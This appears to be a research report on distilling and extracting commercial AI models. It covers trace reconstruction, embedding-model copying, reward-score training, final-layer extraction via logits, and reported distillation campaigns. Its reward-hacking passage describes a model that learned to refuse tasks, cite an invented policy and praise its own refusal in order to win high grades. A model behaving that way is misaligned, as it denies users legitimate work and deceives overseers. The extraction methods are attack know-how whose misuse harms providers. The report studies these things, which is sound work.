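Students trained on reconstructed traces scored 6.4 points higher than the untrained student on MATH500 and 14.0 points higher on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions. These gains are much smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The teacher, GPT-5 mini, scored 92.0% on MATH500 and 82.4% on JEEBench, so training closed about 31% of the gap between student and teacher on MATH500 and 26% on JEEBench. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 10.3 points on MATH500 but only 3.3 on JEEBench.

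Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on answers and summaries harmed the student because it was already well tuned for such problems. Learning to give short answers may have disrupted the step-by-step working it used before. If so, when a provider returns only answers and summaries, training directly on them is a poor way to make a copy.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5 mini, because the reconstruction also relied on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that shows its traces and is about as good as GPT-5 mini at these problems. On both tests, training on R1's own traces worked slightly better than training on the reconstructions, so anyone who wanted a better student could have used R1 without GPT-5 mini.

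The researchers also tried the reconstruction with a much weaker open model in place of R1. The student reached 73.2% on MATH500 and 31.6% on JEEBench. Training on the weaker model's own traces had brought the student to only 63.2% and 19.7%, so GPT-5 mini's outputs must have contributed something in this case. But the student ended up just two points above its untrained score on MATH500, a difference of ten problems. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be more valuable when the closed model is far ahead of every open one, but they did not test that case, which is the one that would worry a provider most.

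Training on the reconstructions also left Qwen's score unchanged at 28.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. GPT-5 mini scored 28.2% in the study's own measurement, slightly below Qwen's score before training, so Qwen was not learning from a stronger model on this test.

Because R1 shows its traces, the researchers could compare training on the real traces with training on reconstructions made with the weaker model. Students trained on the real traces scored 79.8% on MATH500 and 44.8% on JEEBench, compared with 71.8% and 36.3% for students trained on the reconstructions. Even with the real traces, the student recovered only 42% of R1's advantage on MATH500 and 28% on JEEBench. Much of Nie and colleagues' 96% seems to be due to using a teacher nearly identical to the student.

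### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

OpenAI has tested directly whether hiding traces makes its models harder to copy. It published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the scores. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the teacher's exact traces and the other on the summaries that users can see.

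Both students then had a light round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. OpenAI tested them before and after this round on ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, two tests of cybersecurity skill. The scores below are for the largest amount of reasoning the students could use, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
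|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries in all four comparisons. But when students were limited to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, those trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, with 18.0% against 13.6% for traces. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) likewise says that the advantage of traces persisted at higher token budgets after reinforcement learning. Students trained on long traces may reason at length and run out of tokens, although OpenAI's figures do not establish that this caused the reversal.

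OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits how much capability others can extract, and the figures support this. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 73% as high as the one trained on traces on ExploitBench, and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. But its SEC-bench Pro score had risen from 1.5% to 30.6%, which left it 7.8 points behind. An outsider with the means for reinforcement learning could apparently make up for much of what the summaries left out.

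These students also did better with summaries than Zhang and colleagues' students did, but the two experiments used different tasks, models and kinds of summary, and only OpenAI added reinforcement learning. The reported scores include neither the student's starting level nor the teacher's, so readers cannot calculate capability recovery. OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that its traces need protection, though it disclosed the case with the opposite result. It plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

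### Whether training on text counts as distillation

In June 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, argued that distillation through an API is impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, replied that his argument relies on too narrow a definition of distillation.

The claim is most defensible if distillation means matching a teacher's full probabilities, as in the classic form of the method. Commercial APIs do not return full logits, and the uncertainty theorems show how much a top-k list can leave undetermined. Nie and colleagues' top-k students learned almost nothing in mathematics, which is consistent with the claim. But "impossible" is too strong even under this definition, because the same kind of access recovered 46% of the skill in programming, and a student can also approach the teacher's probabilities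 through sampled text, though more slowly.

Common usage supports the broad meaning of distillation that Greenblatt and Lambert use, which includes training on a teacher's text. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines distillation as prompting one model and using its responses to train another, and notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing so. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* likewise defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised use of a model's "outputs or reasoning" to train, reproduce or improve another. Researchers have treated training on a teacher's text as distillation since Kim and Rush's 2016 paper.

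In that sense, the experiments contradict Sanfilippo. Students trained on written solutions gained 96% of one teacher's skill in mathematics and all of another's in programming, and a 14B student rivaled GPT-5-Chat in everyday conversation without using any probabilities. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using only its written traces and answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 81.4% on MATH500 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, well above a Qwen model several times its size that had not been trained this way.

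Sanfilippo's doubts are more reasonable when the model being copied hides its reasoning. The 96% and R1's distilled models both came from teachers that wrote out their working. Training on GPT-5 mini's bare answers and summaries made Zhang and colleagues' student worse at mathematics than it had been with no teacher. Training on reconstructed reasoning traces recovered less than a third of GPT-5 mini's advantage.

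## Experiments on embeddings and reward scores

An embedding API returns the model's whole output, while a chat API returns only a small part of what the model computes. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and the customer receives all of them because the vector is the product. An outsider can therefore train a student model directly on the output it has to reproduce. A reward score is only one number per reply, but an outsider can use it to improve their own model.

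### Why a full vector teaches so much

Companies use embeddings mainly for search. The software computes a vector for every document and one for the query, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the teacher's vector for a text was (0.6, 0.8) while the student's was (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and the student's first number is 0.2 too high and its second 0.2 too low. With text-embedding-3-large, every text provides 3,072 such corrections. Search models normally learn from much less detailed information, such as which of two passages better answers a query.

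This difference may explain why copying an embedding model takes so little computing. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) trained a student with 23 million weights to match the vectors of an open teacher with 109 million. The training took 100 hours on one graphics processor. The student scored 53.9 on BEIR, a collection of search tests, compared with 56.1 for the teacher. Another model of the student's size, trained with the teacher's procedure and data, scored 50.9. The student did this well even though its vectors were still about 0.3 away from the teacher's on average, on a scale where identical vectors are 0 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart.

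Similarity scores alone give the student less to learn from than full vectors do, since each pair of texts provides only one number. In *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026), two students trained on such scores closed 18% and 19% of the gap to their teacher, the open model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), matching full vectors from the same teacher raised a Turkish model's search score from 0.236 to 0.593. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Turkish model had no earlier training for search, while the other students started only about 0.1 behind the teacher and had less to gain.

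In *EmbeddingGemma*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a small open model partly by matching its vectors to those of Gemini Embedding, which Google sells through an API.

### Copies of two commercial models

Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 without knowing how either company had built its model. They collected the models' vectors for about nine million web passages and search queries from MS MARCO, a public Microsoft dataset. They then trained two versions of BERT, an older open model, with 110 million and 340 million weights, to reproduce these vectors.

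The vectors cost an estimated $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training the larger student model took 268 hours on a rented graphics processor and cost about $198, so the total for each copy was less than $300.

The table shows nDCG@10 scores for the larger student. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. In the last column, the original model had already processed the documents, and the student processed only the queries.

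| Model and test | Original | Copy | Copy for queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, searches like the training data | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| Cohere, 17 other collections | 52.8 | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI, searches like the training data | 71.7 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI, 17 other collections | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.4 |

Tamber and colleagues conclude that outsiders can replicate the search quality of commercial embedding models. Their results support this for searches that resemble the training data. On the other collections, both copies scored about 11% lower than the originals, and some individual losses were large. On a set of financial questions, for example, the OpenAI copy scored 40.0 and the original 54.7. Still, the copies had trained on only one dataset, and earlier models trained on that dataset's relevance labels had done worse than keyword search on unfamiliar collections.

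Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. With only 100,000 training texts, the smaller student scored 67.5 on familiar searches when it learned from Cohere's model and 59.4 when it learned from OpenAI's. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model also started from BERT, because Cohere published a BERT-type tokenizer. If so, this would fit the earlier finding that a student learns easily from a teacher with the same starting weights, but Cohere had not confirmed which weights its model started from.

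Tamber and colleagues also trained a student on both companies' vectors, joined end to end. It averaged 57.7 on six tests, compared with 56.7 and 55.0 for the students that each copied one model. They report that it often did better than the commercial originals, but it beat both on only one of the six tests.

This still appears to be the only published attempt to copy commercial embedding models for search. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) discusses such copying as a threat to providers and watermarks as a defence, but later experiments on vector matching have mostly used open models as teachers.

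Outsiders may also have less reason to make a copy now. In *The Commercial Tax*, Sanchez and Dehnad (2026) tested thirteen embedding models on 1,000 questions that each require several Wikipedia passages. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which NVIDIA released in July 2026 and which companies can run on their own machines, placed 69.8% of the required passages among its first five results. Google's model reached 67.2%, Cohere's newer Embed v4 60.2%, and text-embedding-3-large, the model that Tamber and colleagues had copied, 59.5%. This is one test on one kind of question, but an outsider who wants good search can probably do better with an open model than with a copy.

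A copy is also useful to a company that has already embedded millions of documents with a commercial model. Switching to another model would mean embedding them all again, but a copy can embed new queries to search the existing vectors. Using a copy of Cohere's model this way lost less than one point on the unfamiliar collections.

### Why the copy cannot write

Copying a provider's embedding model does not give an outsider its chat model, even if the two are related. According to *Gemini Embedding* (2025), Google started its embedding model from Gemini's weights and trained it further. The embedding model combines its internal values for all the tokens in a text into a single vector and returns no next-token probabilities. A student model trained to match these vectors therefore learns which texts are similar but not how to continue a text.

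The BERT students, for example, approached the originals at search, but their training did not teach them to answer questions or write programs. Some providers of chat models do not sell an embedding model. Anthropic, for instance, refers customers who want one to Voyage AI. Embeddings can also reveal a customer's text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered 47% of short health-related instructions from OpenAI vectors. That is a privacy problem, but it does not help anyone copy the chat model.

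### What a reward score is good for

Few commercial services return the raw scores of a reward model. OpenAI's harm scores come from a classifier with a narrower purpose. But users can ask any capable chat model to grade replies, so the lack of dedicated scoring services is not much of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes this kind of grading among the uses of Claude it attributes to DeepSeek. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* also lists grading as a way to extract capabilities, though it focuses more on the reasoning a model gives for its grade than on the grade.

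The simplest use of a score is to choose among several answers. Suppose an outsider's own model writes four replies to a customer's complaint, and an external grader gives them 4, 7, 9 and 6 out of 10. The outsider sends the third reply, which scored 2.5 points above the average of 6.5, without any training. The gain depends on what the outsider's model can already write, since the best of four poor replies is still poor.

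The same scores can also train the model to write better replies. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which is 1.80 here. The four replies get values of −1.39, 0.28, 1.39 and −0.28. Training then makes replies with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

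The grader only has to provide scores, so an API that returns only text is enough. Because outsiders are training their own model, they don't have to estimate gradients, which they did have to do in prompt tuning.

### How fine the score needs to be

The grader could also rank the replies or mark each one pass or fail. The table shows the training values if the ranking gives 1 to 4 points and the pass mark is 5.

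| Reply | Score out of 10 | Value from score | Value from ranking | Value from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.73 |
| Second | 7 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Third | 9 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| Fourth | 6 | −0.28 | −0.45 | 0.58 |

The ranking preserves the order of the replies but not the distances between them. With pass or fail, the training no longer distinguishes the best reply from two weaker ones. If the pass mark were 3, all four would pass, every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that, in general, a grader that gives every reply in a group the same score adds no information about which ones are better.

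In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per question. Another open model graded each answer against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. A stronger model then assessed the trained models.

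Ratings gave better results than true-or-false marks in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the more capable grader, GPT-OSS-20B, they did better in seven of eight, but most of the gains were below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true-or-false marks were already fairly informative, because an answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. A single pass or fail for the whole answer would probably have given worse results.

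Judged against the majority view of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false marks. Training on the ratings still usually produced better models, probably because ratings led to fewer ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that asking for the verdict before the explanation worked best in 12 of 16 settings, compared with asking for it after the explanation or without one. The wording of the request may therefore matter as much as the scale.

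A model that scores items from 0 to 10 can also give many of them the same score, which hides differences between them. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two commercial Gemini models judged descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft, whose true rewards the researchers knew. Both models were more accurate when they compared two descriptions than when they scored each one separately. The stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0, so about half of the pairs it should have separated were ties. When it ranked the descriptions instead, 2.7% of those pairs were ties. The experiment measured the judgements but did not use them for training.

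Comparing every pair of eight replies takes 28 judgements, while scoring each reply takes only eight. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly scored replies individually and used the grader's token probabilities to make the scores finer. If a grader gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reply scores 7.4. An API that returns log-probabilities for generated tokens provides this information.

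Liu, Yu and colleagues ran open graders on their own machines, as did Zhang, Li and colleagues. A full training run of 1,200 steps involved at least 1.2 million graded replies, which would be a lot to buy from a commercial API. There is therefore good evidence that an external grader can train a model, but little published evidence on how well a closed commercial grader works or what it costs.

### When the score rises and quality falls

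Every grader makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores can learn to exploit those mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model's replies to score highly on the smaller models. The replies' scores from the gold model rose at first and later fell.

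*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *R* is the true gain, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the true gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7. By the time *d* reaches 7.4, the gain has disappeared, and further optimisation makes the model worse than it was at the start. The paper found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

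Choosing the best of a few replies rarely takes a model far along this curve. Picking the best of *n* replies gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d*, its square root, is about 0.8 for four replies and 1.9 for a hundred. Long training runs can go much further.

An outsider could buy a limited number of judgements and train a reward model on them, instead of paying for a grade on every reply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement such a dataset can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

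$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70B reward model, the predicted dependence on *M* fitted the results closely. The first few thousand judgements are therefore worth far more than later ones, and pushing the model further than they support risks making it worse.

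Liu, Yu and colleagues found a more troubling failure. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller graders on its scores. When those graders scored replies without reasoning first, the familiar pattern appeared, in which the training grader's scores rose while the gold standard's fell. Graders that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because models trained with them also earned high scores from the gold standard.

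The replies were often useless. A Llama model with 8 billion weights had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and add a favorable assessment of the refusal. GPT-4.1, the commercial model that grades a widely used test called Arena-Hard, also rated these replies highly. In creative writing, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. An outsider who checked progress only with a second language model could have mistaken these results for a great success.

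## Tests on commercial APIs

The best-documented tests on live commercial services looked for facts that companies keep secret, such as a model's size, some of its weights and how precisely it computes. They did not try to adapt a model or copy its skills. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety.

### The final layer of ada and babbage

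In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including one at OpenAI, recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary API. The queries cost $4 for ada, the smaller model, and $12 for babbage. The researchers say nobody had previously extracted precise information about the inside of a deployed transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

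*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* ran its tests on only five OpenAI models, the only commercial models for which the researchers could get permission in advance, although Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness. OpenAI also helped to check the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. According to their own post about the paper, they had known of the weakness since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it affected commercial services. They told the affected companies in December 2023 and published in March 2024, after Google and OpenAI had changed their APIs.

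| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The hidden size is how many numbers the model passes to its final layer, and it shows up in the outputs because of the softmax bottleneck. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right, so the results are unusually firm evidence about closed models. The company asked the researchers not to publish the two sizes for GPT-3.5-turbo.

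In the last column, only the figures for ada and babbage come from actually recovering the final layer. For the other three models, the researchers estimated the cost without recovering the layer, to keep the weights secure. The paper's summary gives a cost of under $2,000 for recovering the final layer of GPT-3.5-turbo, but that figure is for the "instruct" version. The estimate for the chat version was four times as high.

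The typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. By comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 on the open models where the researchers had first tried the method. In those earlier trials, the method appeared to fail on GPT-2 Small, giving a hidden size of 757 instead of 768. The researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

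### What one layer amounts to

The final layer has one weight for each pair of hidden number and token. The smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model has 4,096 hidden numbers and 32,000 tokens, so its final layer contains about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model's 7 billion. In the 65-billion-weight version, the layer has 262 million weights, or 0.4%. The layer's share is higher in small models with large vocabularies, reaching about a quarter in Qwen3-0.6B. The share for ada was therefore probably well above 2%, but this kind of test can reach only a smaller part of larger, more valuable models.

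The recovered layer also differs from the original in a way that more queries of this kind cannot resolve. In the earlier toy model, two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, produced the logits *a* for *tea*, *b* for *coffee* and *a* − 2*b* for *water*. An outsider could instead describe the model with the numbers *c* = *a* + *b* and *d* = *a* − *b*.

| Token | Original weights (for *a* and *b*) | Equivalent weights (for *c* and *d*) |
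|---|---|---|
| *tea* | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| *coffee* | 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| *water* | 1, −2 | −0.5, 1.5 |

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, then *c* is 3 and *d* is 1, and both sets of weights give the logits 2, 1 and 0. The outputs are the same for every prompt, so they cannot reveal which set the company actually uses. Carlini and colleagues recovered a set of weights that is equivalent in this sense. For babbage, converting it into the original would take a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, about 4.2 million in all, which the outsider does not have. (The errors above are what remained after the researchers had made the best possible conversion, using the true weights.)

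Even the exact original final layer would not run without the earlier layers, which turn a prompt into hidden numbers. Someone who had only the toy model's final layer would know that the logit for *water* is *a* − 2*b*, but not the values of *a* and *b* after "I would like a cup of". Fine-tuning fails for the same reason. Backpropagation could carry the error from the logits back through the recovered layer but no further, because computing the slopes for an earlier layer requires that layer's weights.

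Recovering the next layer down is much harder. The test worked because the final layer only multiplies and adds, which leaves simple relationships among the logits. Earlier layers also contain nonlinear steps, which break those relationships. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, and thought it could "probably not" be used to steal a whole model.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, later estimated the cost of recovering more detail about the final layer alone. The queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For the 70-billion-weight model, the computation after the queries would take thousands of years with the algorithm they tested, though they warn that this is a rough extrapolation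 from much smaller problems. They carried out the full recovery only on an open model with a million weights. Because the signature is so hard to forge, they suggest it could help to prove which model produced a disputed output.

### The size of GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the weakness independently of Carlini's group and published at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they report collecting nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo in February 2024 for less than $1,000. The data pointed to a hidden size between 4,600 and 4,650, but their best guess was 4,096.

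There were two reasons for estimating the hidden size at 4,096. Designers usually choose a power of two, and 4,096 is the one nearest to 4,600. Also, faulty data can only make a model look larger. If 504 of the outputs had been corrupted, for example, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

The argument is reasonable, but the figure of 4,096 was inferred rather than measured. The convention about powers of two is also unreliable for OpenAI, since Carlini's group found that babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 (three times 512). In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues used 4,650 as an upper limit when calculating the cost for GPT-3.5-turbo.

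Both groups found the weakness in a live product at a similar cost, but readers cannot tell whether they agree on the number. The groups tested different versions of the model, and the figure that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues, which could settle the question, remains unpublished.

Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo uses about 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have about that many. Its total could be much higher if the model contains several specialised parts and uses only some of them at a time. This estimate is weaker than either measurement because it depends on the guess that the hidden size is 4,096 and on OpenAI having followed common design practice.

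### Numerical precision from 20 log-probabilities

A single short list of log-probabilities can reveal something about how a company runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, inferred the number format in which several commercial models compute their logits.

The number format FP32 uses 32 bits and can distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by about 0.0000001. BF16 uses 16 bits, which makes computation faster, but its steps near 1 are about 0.008. An API may return log-probabilities in FP32 even if the model computed the logits in BF16, but the differences between the log-probabilities still reflect the coarser steps. If all logits were multiples of 0.25, such as 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75, the log-probabilities would look irregular, because log-softmax subtracts the same constant from each logit and that constant is usually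 not a multiple of 0.25. The differences between them would still be exact multiples of 0.25.

| Models | Format of the logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | FP32 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 | FP32 |

The researchers repeated the test with 100 prompts per model, and at least 97% of the results agreed for each model. But neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed the findings. The BF16 result for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is strong because coarse steps are very unlikely to appear in 20 log-probabilities by chance. The FP32 result for Gemini 2.0 is weaker because the test reports FP32 whenever it finds no coarse steps, and any further FP32 arithmetic on the logits could erase those steps. Google may therefore have computed Gemini 2.0's logits in a coarser format and adjusted them afterwards.

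The format of the logits is probably most useful for checking on providers, since a change could show that a company had switched to a cheaper way of running a model without telling its customers. It does not show how the company stores the rest of the weights, which can use a different format in each layer, and it does not help outsiders adapt or copy the model.

### Tests on more recent services

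OpenAI has since retired most of the models in these tests. The dates below come from its announcement that it would retire ada and babbage, its *Deprecations* page, and an October 2026 notice in which it added GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

| Model | What the tests revealed | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| ada and babbage | hidden size and final layer | 4 January 2024 |
| babbage-002, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | hidden size | 28 September 2026 |
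| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | estimate of hidden size | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4 | number format | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | number format | 14 January 2027 |

No published test since 2024 appears to have recovered more of a commercial model's weights. The queries Carlini's group relied on no longer work on major models, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026). Recent studies of live services have covered many more models but revealed less about the internals of each.

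In the largest such test, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) looked for unannounced changes in 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider). Every hour, they sent each endpoint a one-letter prompt and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they gathered 1.7 million responses from ten providers and flagged 37 suspected changes, including one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to the copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. They found none in the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself.

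At GPT-4.1's prices, using log-probabilities to check one endpoint for changes every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only text. In laboratory trials on open models, the method could detect even a single step of fine-tuning. However, it cannot distinguish a change to the model from a change to the hardware or software that runs it. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

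Text-only monitoring has since become cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports a method that needs no log-probabilities, costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and works across 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Text can also reveal which model a service uses. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security research, describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

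Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's size from text as well. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,311 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year a little-known institution opened. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it must store them in its weights, and larger models can store more. Li measured this relationship on 93 open models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of 97 closed ones.

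The estimates are coarse, with a 90% range that extends about threefold in either direction. For an estimate of 1 trillion weights, that range is about 330 billion to 3 trillion. A model that refuses to answer some questions will also seem smaller than it is. Li notes that estimates based on a model's price and speed have a narrower range, though still at least twofold. Outsiders can therefore still estimate a model's size when its provider withholds log-probabilities, but less precisely.

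In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much an outsider could learn about a model's architecture from an API's response times and the log-probability of each generated token, which some APIs still return. They tested 32 open models and no commercial ones. Their estimates of the hidden size were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For larger models, estimates of the total number of weights were off by about 65% when the method used its own estimate of the hidden size.

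This took a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method would have needed. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and the resulting figure might be no better than Li's. Commercial services also run on varied hardware and under changing loads, which would make response times harder to interpret than in the laboratory.

In a laboratory experiment, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered weights equivalent to the complete final layer of a very small open model, without using any log-probabilities (*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*).

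### Parameters and ability

*From Models to Services* distinguishes exact extraction, which recovers a model's parameters, from functional imitation, which trains a cheaper model on its outputs. Success at one does not imply success at the other. Carlini and colleagues extracted babbage's final layer for $12, but that layer cannot generate text by itself. Tamber and colleagues spent less than $300 to train a copy of Cohere's embedding model. In many cases the copy worked nearly as well for search as the original, although they recovered none of Cohere's weights. Imitation does not require the original weights because many different sets of weights can produce similar behaviour.

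The two kinds of leak are connected, because knowing the structure of the final layer can make it cheaper to obtain a model's full probabilities, which an outsider could then use for distillation. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this only makes a known threat more efficient, and that knowing a model's hidden size does not improve a competitor's model. The distillation experiments by Nie and colleagues support this argument, since full logits added little once the student models had the teacher's written solutions.

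In 2024, Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering weights posed a greater threat to companies than distillation did. They also wrote, in their post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, that stealing or distilling a model would generally be no cheaper than training one's own. Published tests give little reason to doubt this for stealing weights, since nobody has reported recovering weights beyond the final layer of a commercial language model. But the claim now looks overstated for distillation, given how cheaply Tamber and colleagues copied two embedding models and how well an open model learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat in conversation.

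## Distillation campaigns that providers have reported

In a laboratory experiment, a student model trained on just 2,000 written solutions recovered nearly all of a small teacher model's skill in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say that competitors have been collecting their models' outputs for the same purpose, and Anthropic says that millions of its models' outputs have been collected.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first detailed counts.

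### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies. The exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers that run large numbers of accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
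|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | multi-step coding, tool use |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%, but DeepSeek's requests are the most relevant to the question of scores. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric (a list of criteria), and so used it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges involved grading. Even if all of them did, with one reply graded in each, they would amount to an eighth of the 1.2 million graded replies in Liu, Yu and colleagues' training run with open graders.

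Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

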